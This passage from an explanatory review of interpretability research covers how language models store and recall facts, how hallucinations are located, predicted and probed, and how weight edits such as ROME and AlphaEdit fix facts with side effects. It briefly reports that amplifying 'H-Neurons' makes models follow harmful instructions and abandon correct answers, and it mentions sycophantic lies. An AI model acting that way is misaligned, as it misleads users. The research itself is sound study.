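Neuron 1 has the same activation, 0.8, for the Eiffel Tower and for jazz, so its value alone can't distinguish them. Using both neurons, the model identifies each feature correctly when it appears alone. If the Eiffel Tower and tax law appear together, the activations add up to −0.2 and 0.6, the Eiffel Tower's score falls to 0.2, and the model misses it. Sharing neurons therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

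Switching off neuron 1 would remove the model's information about the Eiffel Tower, jazz and tax law. An investigator who checked only the Eiffel Tower and other landmarks would miss the effect on jazz and tax law, and might conclude that the neuron was specific to the Eiffel Tower.

In Yona and colleagues' study, closely related entities sometimes shared a neuron. The same neuron ranked first for Madrid and for the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another ranked first for Japan and the Empire of Japan. Each neuron may therefore respond to something the two entities have in common.

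Models also hold information in more than one place, so removing one copy may have no visible effect. Related neurons can be hard to tell apart too. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) found that 19 of 22 neurons selected for predicting hallucination closely tracked other neurons.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured how many layers a model needs to recall a fact. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let some layers process Merkel's name normally and gave the others vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the others to process her name. They repeated this until they had a set in which every layer was necessary.

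Across 2,000 facts per model, Llama 3.1 8B needed about five layers on average to produce the right answer, and Qwen3 8B needed about seven. A third of Llama's sets of layers and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer in between. In more than 80% of cases, a second search found a different set that also worked, usually deeper in the model. For about a third of the prompts, the first part of one set worked with the last part of the other.

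This gives another explanation for the gap between tracing and editing. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, wherever the fact is stored. The second sets are harder to interpret because Hochman and colleagues found them by forcing the model to work without its usual layers, and they don't know whether the model uses these alternatives in ordinary runs.

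Even a single fact may be too broad a target to search for in the weights. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the facts a model acquires depend on the task used to test it, so it searches for separate weights for each combination of fact and task.

### Absent, unrecalled and overridden facts

A wrong answer can mean that the model never stored the fact, that it stored the fact but failed to recall it, or that it recalled the fact but something else overrode it. The user sees the same false answer in each case. The table gives the expected results of three tests.

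| Failure | Supply the passage leading up to the fact | Offer the right answer among wrong ones | Inspect the middle layers during the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stored | The model still gets it wrong | It ranks the right answer no higher than a plausible guess | No sign of the right answer |
| Stored but not recalled | The model often completes it correctly | It ranks the right answer highly | Little or no sign of the right answer |
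| Recalled, then overridden | The model may get it right if the passage weakens the competing answer | It ranks the right answer highly | The right answer gains support, then loses it |

Calderon and colleagues used the first test to check storage and found that popular and obscure Wikipedia facts differed mostly in recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without written reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Model size had a larger effect on storage. The share of facts that Gemma 3 models had not stored fell from 85% in the smallest version to 23% in the largest.

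The second test distinguishes recall from recognition. Most models did worse on questions that reversed the order in which Wikipedia gave the fact when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when the questions were multiple-choice. Written reasoning also helped models recover a much larger share of the facts they had stored than of the facts they had not, for which the share was at most about 20%. Because the researchers had sorted the facts into these two groups using a different test, this result is evidence that the groups really differ.

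Researchers can also look for signs of the right answer inside a model. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2024) used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, to choose the best of 30 generated answers. This gave early evidence that models encode information about correctness and that this information could improve their answers.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They trained a probe to judge from the model's activations, as it processed the question and answer together, whether the answer was correct. For each question, they measured knowledge as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scored higher.

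The probe ranked answers better than any score based on the model's output probabilities, for every model and type of question. The average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. Sampling more answers would be a very inefficient way to recover such facts.

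One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "BMW" near the bottom. This single case is weak evidence, because there were only six candidate answers, two of them right, and a random ordering would put both right answers on top one time in 15. The word "Volvo" was also in the question. The averages are better evidence, because most questions did not contain such a clue.

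The experiment doesn't establish that a stronger association overrode a stored fact in the B58 answer, although it looks that way. The probe was run on the question together with the right answer, so it tested whether the model could recognise that answer. The model may never have recalled "Volvo" while it was producing "BMW". To show that it did, an investigator would have to convert the intermediate vectors from that run into token scores and find that the score for "Volvo" rose before "BMW" overtook it. Removing whatever favoured "BMW" should then make the model answer "Volvo".

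### Why a missing fact has no location

Causal tracing starts with a run in which the model answers correctly. Hase and colleagues excluded facts that GPT-J got wrong, so that there would be something to locate, and Hochman and colleagues did the same with their models. The results therefore describe successful recall. If DeepSeek-V3 never learned Kalai's birthday, it gives the correct date only a tiny probability in the normal run. Adding noise can't lower that probability much, and no saved vector would restore the answer.

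An investigator could trace "15-06" instead and might find activations that made this date more likely, but those activations need not come from any record of Kalai. In Meng and colleagues' picture of a feedforward layer, the table W returns a value for every key, including the keys of people the model has never encountered, whereas a database lookup can come back empty.

Suppose the table holds two people's birthdays, with values v₁ for 15 June and v₂ for 9 March. Their keys are perpendicular and of length 1. A third person, whose birthday is not in the table, has a key that overlaps with the first by 0.6 and with the second by 0.3. The table then returns 0.6v₁ + 0.3v₂, which favours 15 June. An investigator could trace this answer to the weights that hold the first person's birthday. Those weights are correct, and changing them to fix the third person's birthday could damage the only fact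 they hold.

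## Looking for the mechanism that decides whether to answer

When DeepSeek-V3 makes up a birthday it never learned, something in its calculation has made a date more likely than "I don't know". That mechanism could be located in the weights, even though the birthday itself isn't stored there. Researchers have looked for such a mechanism in other models, with some success.

### The familiar-name circuit

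In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They first prompted it like a base model, giving it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting. It continued with "Pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. When they asked it in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it declined to name one.

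The researchers built a replacement model to find out what produced the refusal. Single neurons are hard to interpret because of superposition, so the replacement uses 30 million features in place of the neurons in Haiku's feedforward layers. Each feature is active on only a few texts, which researchers read to label it. For a given prompt, they can draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the activation of other features and the score of the next token. Because the graph describes the replacement model rather than Haiku itself, they tested its predictions by changing the same features in Haiku and checking whether the output changed.

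In the Batkin chat, a group of "can't answer" features pushed the model towards an apology. Features that respond to any chat prompt activate this group, so Haiku declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to the push, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to output "Basketball".

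This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not available. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known member of their own team, it declined to answer.

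| Question | Suppression of the "can't answer" features | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Too little | Declines |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strong | "Basketball" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Too little | Declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaker than for Jordan, but enough | A paper by other people |

The interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. The same change in the Batson prompt made it invent an answer. Weakening these features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. In the Karpathy prompt, weakening them enough made the model decline to answer. The Karpathy result is the most relevant to diagnosis because the intervention prevented a false answer that the model had given without it.

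Under this account, activating the unfamiliar-name features should have made Haiku decline the Jordan question, but it did not. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change features by much more than their normal activations to get interesting effects, which they take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. The replacement model reproduces Haiku imperfectly and copies its attention patterns without explaining them. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

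Even so, this is one of the most specific explanations of a natural hallucination. It also suggests that the check is crude. Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku may just be using the familiarity of a name to make a plausible guess about whether it can answer. The circuit would fail the same way whether the model never stored one of Karpathy's titles or stored it but failed to recall it.

Kalai's birthday could be another case of this kind. Kalai has published many papers, so DeepSeek-V3 may have features for the name without having the date. Someone would have to trace DeepSeek-V3 itself to find out, because a circuit in Haiku may not exist in another company's model.

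### Entity recognition in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal vector x as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. For any one token, nearly all the activations are zero.

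The researchers asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. They scored each feature by subtracting the share of known entities that activated it from the share of unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find a feature that worked for all four types of entity, they scored each type separately and kept the feature whose lowest score was highest. They chose a feature for known entities in the same way.

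The resulting features are quite general. The known-entity feature is active on the film title "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity feature is active on the invented title "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled name "Michael Joordan". The researchers acknowledge that the labels are imperfect, because a model can guess a fact about someone it doesn't know or fail to recall one about a celebrity.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's pattern to the model's vectors and asked 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. They used randomly chosen features as a control. Adding the unknown-entity pattern made the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model decline to answer nearly every time. Preventing the model's layers from writing that pattern made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity pattern reduced refusals only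 slightly, although in one example it made the model invent a birth date, 1 August 1994, for a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of the effect seems to work through attention. The attention heads that copy facts about an entity to the end of the prompt attend less to unknown entities than to known ones. Adding the unknown-entity pattern reduced their attention even to a known entity. The mechanism that decides whether to answer is therefore partly entangled with the one that recalls the fact, so it is harder to adjust one without affecting the other.

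The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. It seems that the base model already distinguished familiar from unfamiliar entities and post-training connected this distinction to refusing. This supports the view that a model trained to abstain is at least partly using information it already had.

A model can recognize an entity and still answer wrongly, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they found one that is active on text about undisclosed or unknown things, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a 73% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50%. The feature is useful, but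 it would miss many errors or flag many right answers.

### H-Neurons

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the more ambitious claim that whether a model is hallucinating can be predicted from fewer than one in 1,000 of its neurons. The paper calls these H-Neurons, for "hallucination-associated neurons".

They sampled ten answers from the model to each of a set of TriviaQA trivia questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining. This removed questions that the model sometimes got right by luck, though the ten wrong answers did not have to be the same. Another model, GPT-4o, then marked the tokens that contained the answer, so that phrases like "The answer is" would not add noise to the signal.

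For each neuron j and token t, they calculated a contribution score:

contribution(j, t) = ‖h(j, t)‖ / ‖h(t)‖

A neuron's contribution is the length of the vector it adds divided by the length of the layer's whole output. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and its fixed pattern has length 0.2. It adds a vector of length 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so if the layer's output has length 30, its contribution is 0.6 / 30 = 0.02. A high activation is not enough for a large contribution, because a neuron with a tiny pattern hardly changes the output. For each response, the researchers averaged each neuron's contributions over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens.

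They then trained a classifier to output 1 for the answer tokens of a false response and 0 for everything else. The zeros included the answer tokens of true responses and the remaining tokens of both kinds of response. This discourages the classifier from choosing neurons that respond to any answer, or to any text in a false response. The classifier multiplies each neuron's average contribution by a weight θ, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. Training minimises

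prediction loss + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

The penalty sets most neurons' weights to zero, because a neuron gets a nonzero weight only if using it lowers the prediction loss by more than λ per unit of weight. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, they make up about 0.01% of the 348,160 feedforward neurons, or roughly 35.

The choice of λ matters for the later experiments. Gao and colleagues picked the value that gave the highest sum of detection accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They wanted to avoid including neurons that the model needs for other purposes, but this means they chose the set partly because suppressing it did little damage to TriviaQA performance.

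They tested the classifiers on new answers to TriviaQA, on biomedical questions from BioASQ, and on questions about invented things, such as the maker of a medicine that does not exist. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each cell gives the accuracy with H-Neurons, then with random neurons.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
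| Mistral-7B | 78.4% / 61.7% | 75.5% / 59.4% | 91.1% / 80.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% / 62.0% | 71.0% / 56.0% | 71.9% / 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% / 65.2% | 72.0% / 61.8% | 95.9% / 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% / 56.1% | 66.0% / 52.9% | 43.1% / 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% / 68.4% | 74.3% / 66.9% | 96.7% / 69.6% |

The H-Neurons did better than random neurons in every comparison in the table except one. For Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, they did worse than both random neurons and a coin toss. This exception is important because inventing details about something that doesn't exist is a very clear form of hallucination.

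A handful of random neurons also did better than chance, reaching 56–68% accuracy on TriviaQA, where half of the test answers were false. Information about whether an answer is wrong must therefore be spread quite widely through the model. The selected neurons did better than random ones, which shows that they carry more of this information than most neurons, but not that it is located only in them.

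Gao and colleagues next multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. At higher factors, the models were generally more likely to accept a false premise, adopt misleading information from the prompt, give up a correct answer when the user objected, and follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply with the user, and that hallucination is one result of it.

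This idea fits the evidence that scoring can teach models to always give an answer. But the four tests measure compliance, not how often a model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions. Compliance is also not always a fault. One test penalises a model for following false information in a supplied text, though a faithful summariser should follow the text. The trend also had exceptions, and Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination.

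The classifiers still predicted errors better than chance when applied to the base versions of the same models, and post-training had changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. This is good evidence that the predictive signal forms in pretraining, but it does not show that these neurons cause base models to give false answers.

### Five checks on a claim about location

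Cavus and colleagues re-examined H-Neurons, and their study is a good example of how to judge a claim that a behaviour is located in particular neurons. They ran Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open (questions from web users).

The detection result replicated. Classifiers using four to nine neurons in Gemma had an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues say the first two results exceed those in the original study, but that claim is unsupported because it compares AUROC with accuracy.

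Their main concern is how a sparse classifier selects between neurons that behave alike. Suppose two neurons always make the same contribution, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. The penalty that Gao and colleagues used is |2| + |0| = 2 if one neuron gets all the weight, and |1| + |1| = 2 if the weight is split evenly. Because the penalty is the same either way, small accidents in the data can decide which neuron becomes an "H-Neuron". A penalty on squared weights would be 4 for the first option and 2 for the split, so the classifier would keep both neurons.

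The table gives the five checks, with the results for Gemma 3 4B in the order TriviaQA, BioASQ, NQ-Open where there are three.

| Check | Cause for concern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation: does a neuron outside the set closely track each selected one? | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 with an outside neuron | 7 of 10, 8 of 8 and 4 of 4 neurons |
| Stability: does the procedure pick the same neurons from resampled training data? | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69 and 0.45 |
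| Method: does a penalty on squared weights rank the same neurons highest? | Less than 50% in common | 10%, 25% and 0% |
| Intervention: does switching off the neurons do more than switching off random ones in the same layers? | No difference from random neurons | TriviaQA accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%; 48.2% with random neurons |
| Generality: do different question sets and models yield the same neurons? | Overlap at or near zero | No neuron common to all three question sets |

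Overlap here is the number of neurons two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two runs each pick ten neurons and share six, the overlap is 6/14, or about 0.43. So a second run on slightly different data would replace roughly four of the ten TriviaQA neurons. Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as rules of thumb, but the results for correlation and method are so far past them that the exact thresholds hardly matter.

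The intervention result is harder to interpret than the others. Switching these neurons off lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. If the neurons caused false answers, one might expect the model to become more accurate, or at least to abstain more. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. The grader marked refusals as incorrect, so either drop could reflect more abstention, more false answers or both.

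Cavus and colleagues treat the drop as a causal effect beyond that of random neurons, but their evidence for this is thin. The gap between the H-Neurons and the random ones was only one percentage point, and the significance test they report compares switching the H-Neurons off with leaving them alone, not with switching off random ones. They also did not check whether the intervention made the model worse in general.

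The generality check gave mixed results. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance. One of these, in layer 16, also appeared in the MedGemma selection for BioASQ. Testing that neuron on its own would be sensible, but Cavus and colleagues did not do so. The BioASQ and NQ-Open selections had no neurons in common, yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ. One would expect this if many neurons carry the same signal and each run picks a different sample of them.

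Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tried the method on six subjects, including law, finance, moral judgement and flaws in computer code. Across five small open models, the classifiers' average AUROC was 0.78 on the subject they were trained on, but only 0.56 on a different one. Switching off the neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

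They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons for different kinds of knowledge. That may be true, but their tasks also differ in format, and they count every wrong answer as a hallucination. In the finance task, for example, the model labels the sentiment of a sentence. If its errors mostly come from choosing one label too often, a classifier could do well by detecting that label, but would then fail on any other task. A learned preference for a particular label could also explain why one classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, far worse than guessing. The safest reading is that the signal transfers fairly well between sets of short factual questions, but poorly to tasks of a different kind.

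### Probes on internal activations

A probe for detecting false statements can read the whole vector at a token, so there is no need to find particular neurons. The simplest version multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability that the token belongs to a false statement.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.998 for separating true from false statements, using 400 short statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. Each false statement differs from a true one only in the answer, such as Berlin instead of Paris for the capital of France. The researchers wrote these errors themselves, and a model that answers "Paris" when asked can easily have activations that mark "Berlin" as wrong. Errors that the model itself produces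 are harder to detect.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) ran a much more realistic test in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had models write long, detailed answers, and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each name, date and citation as supported or not. They then trained probes to predict the labels. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison method, semantic entropy, measures disagreement between repeated answers.

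| Test | Simple probe | Probe with small trained additions to the model | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Long medical answers | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Trivia questions | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Obeso and colleagues kept the medical and mathematical test sets out of the training data, so the good results on them suggest that the probes transfer to new sets of questions. Probes trained on long answers also did almost as well on trivia as those trained on trivia, but probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than those trained on long answers. Most earlier research used short questions, so its results probably overstate how well probes would work on a typical chatbot's output.

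The labels limit how far anyone can trust these numbers. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels, and a probe can learn to repeat the labeller's errors.

An AUROC of 0.90 is also less useful in practice than it sounds, and a probe of the same quality becomes less useful as models improve. The best probes caught about 70% of false items in long text when the threshold was set to flag 10% of true ones. Suppose an answer contains 1,000 names and dates, of which 100 are false. The probe flags 70 of the false ones and 90 of the 900 true ones, so more than half of its warnings are wrong. If only ten are false, it flags seven of them and 99 true ones, so about 93% of its warnings are wrong.

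*Grounding Probes* (2026) found this effect in a test of faithfulness to source documents. Its probes had an overall AUROC of 0.88–0.89 on data where about 35% of responses contained hallucinations. For two models with hallucination rates near 10%, the F1 score was only about 0.40. F1 combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of errors caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to make a model abstain. When any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer and output "I don't know" instead. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this loss too large for real use.

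### What the probes detect

Two findings suggest that a probe often detects something other than a model's internal uncertainty about its own answer. Obeso and colleagues fed text written by one model into another and ran the second model's probe on it. The AUROC was typically only 0.02–0.04 lower than when the probe judged its own model's text. *Grounding Probes* also uses a separate "observer" model to read the text. The observer didn't write the false statement, so its activations can't contain the cause. They can only show that the statement appears false, or unsupported, when a model reads it.

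Obeso and colleagues found that probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model lacks the knowledge to recognise some of the larger one's statements as true. This does not rule out a signal available only to the model that wrote the text, but a probe can evidently get most of its accuracy without one.

What a probe detects can also depend on context. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth transferred to the other four. The probes did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. After such an instruction, the user expects a false statement. The probes may therefore have learned partly to detect whether a statement is expected, which usually coincides with whether it is true.

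### Predicting, influencing and locating

Predicting a hallucination, influencing whether it happens and locating its cause are different achievements, and success at one is only weak evidence of success at the others. A hypothetical model with three simple parts shows how researchers could do one without the others. The model declines questions by default, but it has just given a false birthday for a familiar person.

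| Invented part | Active when | Predicts which answers are false? | Effect of changing it | Part of the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity feature | The name is familiar | Poorly, since it is also active for correct answers | Switching it off makes the model decline | Yes |
| Mismatch neuron | The date just written conflicts with other information in the model | Well | Switching it off changes nothing | No |
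| Danger feature | The user asks for something dangerous | No | Switching it on makes the model decline | No |

Searching for the best predictor of the error would lead to the mismatch neuron, which only reacts to the error. Searching for anything that could prevent the error might lead to the danger feature, which was inactive when the model answered. The familiarity feature contributed to the error, but a search for neurons that separate false answers from true ones would probably miss it. H-Neurons could also be partly reacting to the error, because Gao and colleagues measured them at the tokens of the answer, when the model had already begun to write it.

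Showing that a part helps cause a false answer takes a stricter test. The part has to be active in the run that produced the answer, and setting it to the level it has when the model declines should make the model decline. Equally large changes to other parts should not have the same effect. The Karpathy experiment comes close to passing, since several known-answer features were active and weakening them led to a refusal. The main doubt is the size of the changes. Ferrando and colleagues also made large changes, adding patterns about twice as long as the vectors they were changing. Their random controls therefore show that the direction matters, but not that the features decide the outcome at their normal strength.

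The familiar-name account, if correct, explains why Haiku named a paper but not why it chose the ImageNet paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model made a reasonable guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the ImageNet paper is famous in that field. Switching off the known-answer features would be a poor fix, because the same features let the model answer the question about Jordan. To avoid the error without losing correct answers, Haiku would need a signal for whether it can recall one of Karpathy's titles, which familiarity with his name does not provide.

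## Changing the weights and checking for side effects

Anyone repairing a model has to correct the false answer without spoiling the right ones. A careful repair therefore goes through these steps:

1. Ask the question repeatedly, in several wordings, and record the answers. Record the model's scores on general tests too.
2. Choose a method. A direct edit suits a single wrong or outdated fact. Steering or further training suits a fault that appears across many questions.
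3. Apply the method to a copy of the model.
4. Test the copy on the corrected question, paraphrases of it, facts that follow from the correction, unrelated facts and general ability.
5. Keep the copy only if the gains are worth the losses.

Editing a fact in the weights also requires knowing the correct answer. Someone who knew only that Kalai was born in autumn could not use an edit to correct the birthday the model gives.

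### Editing one fact

ROME, the editing method from Meng and colleagues, changes a feedforward layer's outgoing weights, W, so that a subject's key k returns a new value v. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simplified version of its formula:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Wk is the layer's current output for that key, so v − Wk is the correction needed. Multiplying by kᵀ ties the correction to this key, and dividing by kᵀk scales it to the right size. Causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same method to a non-Transformer model.

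Under this formula, the edit also changes the output for other subjects whose keys overlap with k. If another subject has key q, its output changes by (v − Wk) × (kᵀq)/(kᵀk). When both keys have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, this change is 60% of the intended correction. The full version of ROME reduces this spillover for typical keys but does not remove it.

### An edit that fails on a consequence

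*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, although Jakub Pachocki has taken over the post. The table shows how someone might check an edit that corrects this error. The answers after the edit are invented for illustration.

| Check | Question | Right answer | Answer after the edit | Result |
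|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected question | Who is OpenAI's chief scientist? | Jakub Pachocki | Jakub Pachocki | Pass |
| Paraphrase | Who holds the post of chief scientist at OpenAI? | Jakub Pachocki | Jakub Pachocki | Pass |
| Fact needed for the consequence | In which country was Jakub Pachocki born? | Poland | Poland | Pass |
| Consequence | In which country was OpenAI's chief scientist born? | Poland | Russia | Fail |
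| Reversed question | At which company is Jakub Pachocki chief scientist? | OpenAI | "I don't know" | Fail |
| Unrelated fact | Who is OpenAI's chief executive? | Sam Altman | Sam Altman | Pass |
| General ability | A standard set of exam questions | 57% correct before the edit | 57% correct | Pass |

The third check shows that Pachocki's correct birthplace is stored in the model, so missing information doesn't explain the wrong answer. The model may have learned the answer to the combined question separately. Huang and colleagues found that models could answer some multi-step questions correctly while getting the first step wrong, which suggests that they had memorised some of the combined answers. The edit fails on the reversed question because ROME changes an association in only one direction. Meng and colleagues say that changing both directions takes two edits.

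Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such consequences, which they call ripple effects, on a large scale. They counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and asked only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, the weight-editing methods averaged only 38–66% accuracy. Edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same person, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for Prince. They carried over to logical consequences much less often, especially for well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 54% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave better results than changing the weights.

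An edit can remove one hallucination and create several others. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failed answers from each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave the old answer in only 20–27% of these cases, abstained in 31–45%, and gave a different wrong answer or unrelated text in 35–42%.

Researchers are still trying to solve this problem. One recent attempt is *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

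### Success under realistic testing

Early editing studies reported near-perfect success on the direct question, but their tests were too easy. Huang and colleagues found that an unedited Llama 2 7B correctly answered 37–61% of the questions in three popular test sets. They built a new set from questions that each model had answered wrongly. A fine-tuning method called FT-M, which had scored almost 100% on the old sets, corrected only about 60% of these errors in two of the three models.

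In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap. They used six methods to correct questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, making each edit separately on the original model. Average success was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual testing procedure.

The usual test of an edited model gives it two kinds of help that no user could provide. As the model produces its answer, the tester feeds it the correct tokens so far, so an early mistake cannot lead to later ones. The tester also cuts off the output at the length of the right answer, which hides anything the model would have added. For example, one edited model correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st, but then continued, "ends at noon on April 2nd". When Llama 3 8B was edited with ROME and given only the question, its success rate was 95% with the cut-off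 and 48% without it.

The methods varied widely around the average of 38.5%. FT-M, ROME and a related method called MEMIT each corrected 55–61% of the errors, while GRACE, which stores corrections in an added lookup table, corrected 1.2%. Yet GRACE did best on the direct question in Huang and colleagues' tests. This discrepancy probably arises because GRACE depends on the exact form of the prompt. In a controlled test by Yang and colleagues, adding ordinary task instructions before the question lowered GRACE's score from almost 100% to 41%, even with the usual help.

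### Damage from many edits

A developer would have many facts to correct, and edits interfere with one another. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%. ROME had corrected 55–70% of errors, depending on the model, when edits were made one at a time, but after 1,000 edits only 0.1% of its corrections still worked.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, addressed this by restricting edits to directions that other facts do not use. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a table K₀ and calculated a projection P that removes from any edit Δ the part that would affect those keys:

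(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In a simplified example, each key has two numbers. The key to protect is (1, 0) and the key to edit is (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary edit would pass 60% of the correction to the protected fact. With the projection, the edit uses only the second number, so the protected fact doesn't change. The drawback is that the change to the weights must be 1.25 times as large as in an ordinary edit to have its full effect. If the overlap between the keys were 0.995 instead of 0.6, the change would have to be about ten times as large.

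After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. But AlphaEdit also lowered the model's score on closely related facts that should have stayed the same, from 89.5% to 67.9%. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately, because Fang and colleagues treat directions that those keys barely use as free for edits to change.

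Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these scores and then continued editing. At 5,000 edits, success on Llama 3 8B was 49%, no better than chance, because the test only compares the probabilities of two answers. By 10,000 edits, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. The method also largely failed on Gemma 2 and Phi-3, whose layers are built differently. The edited models produced incoherent text even after 2,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

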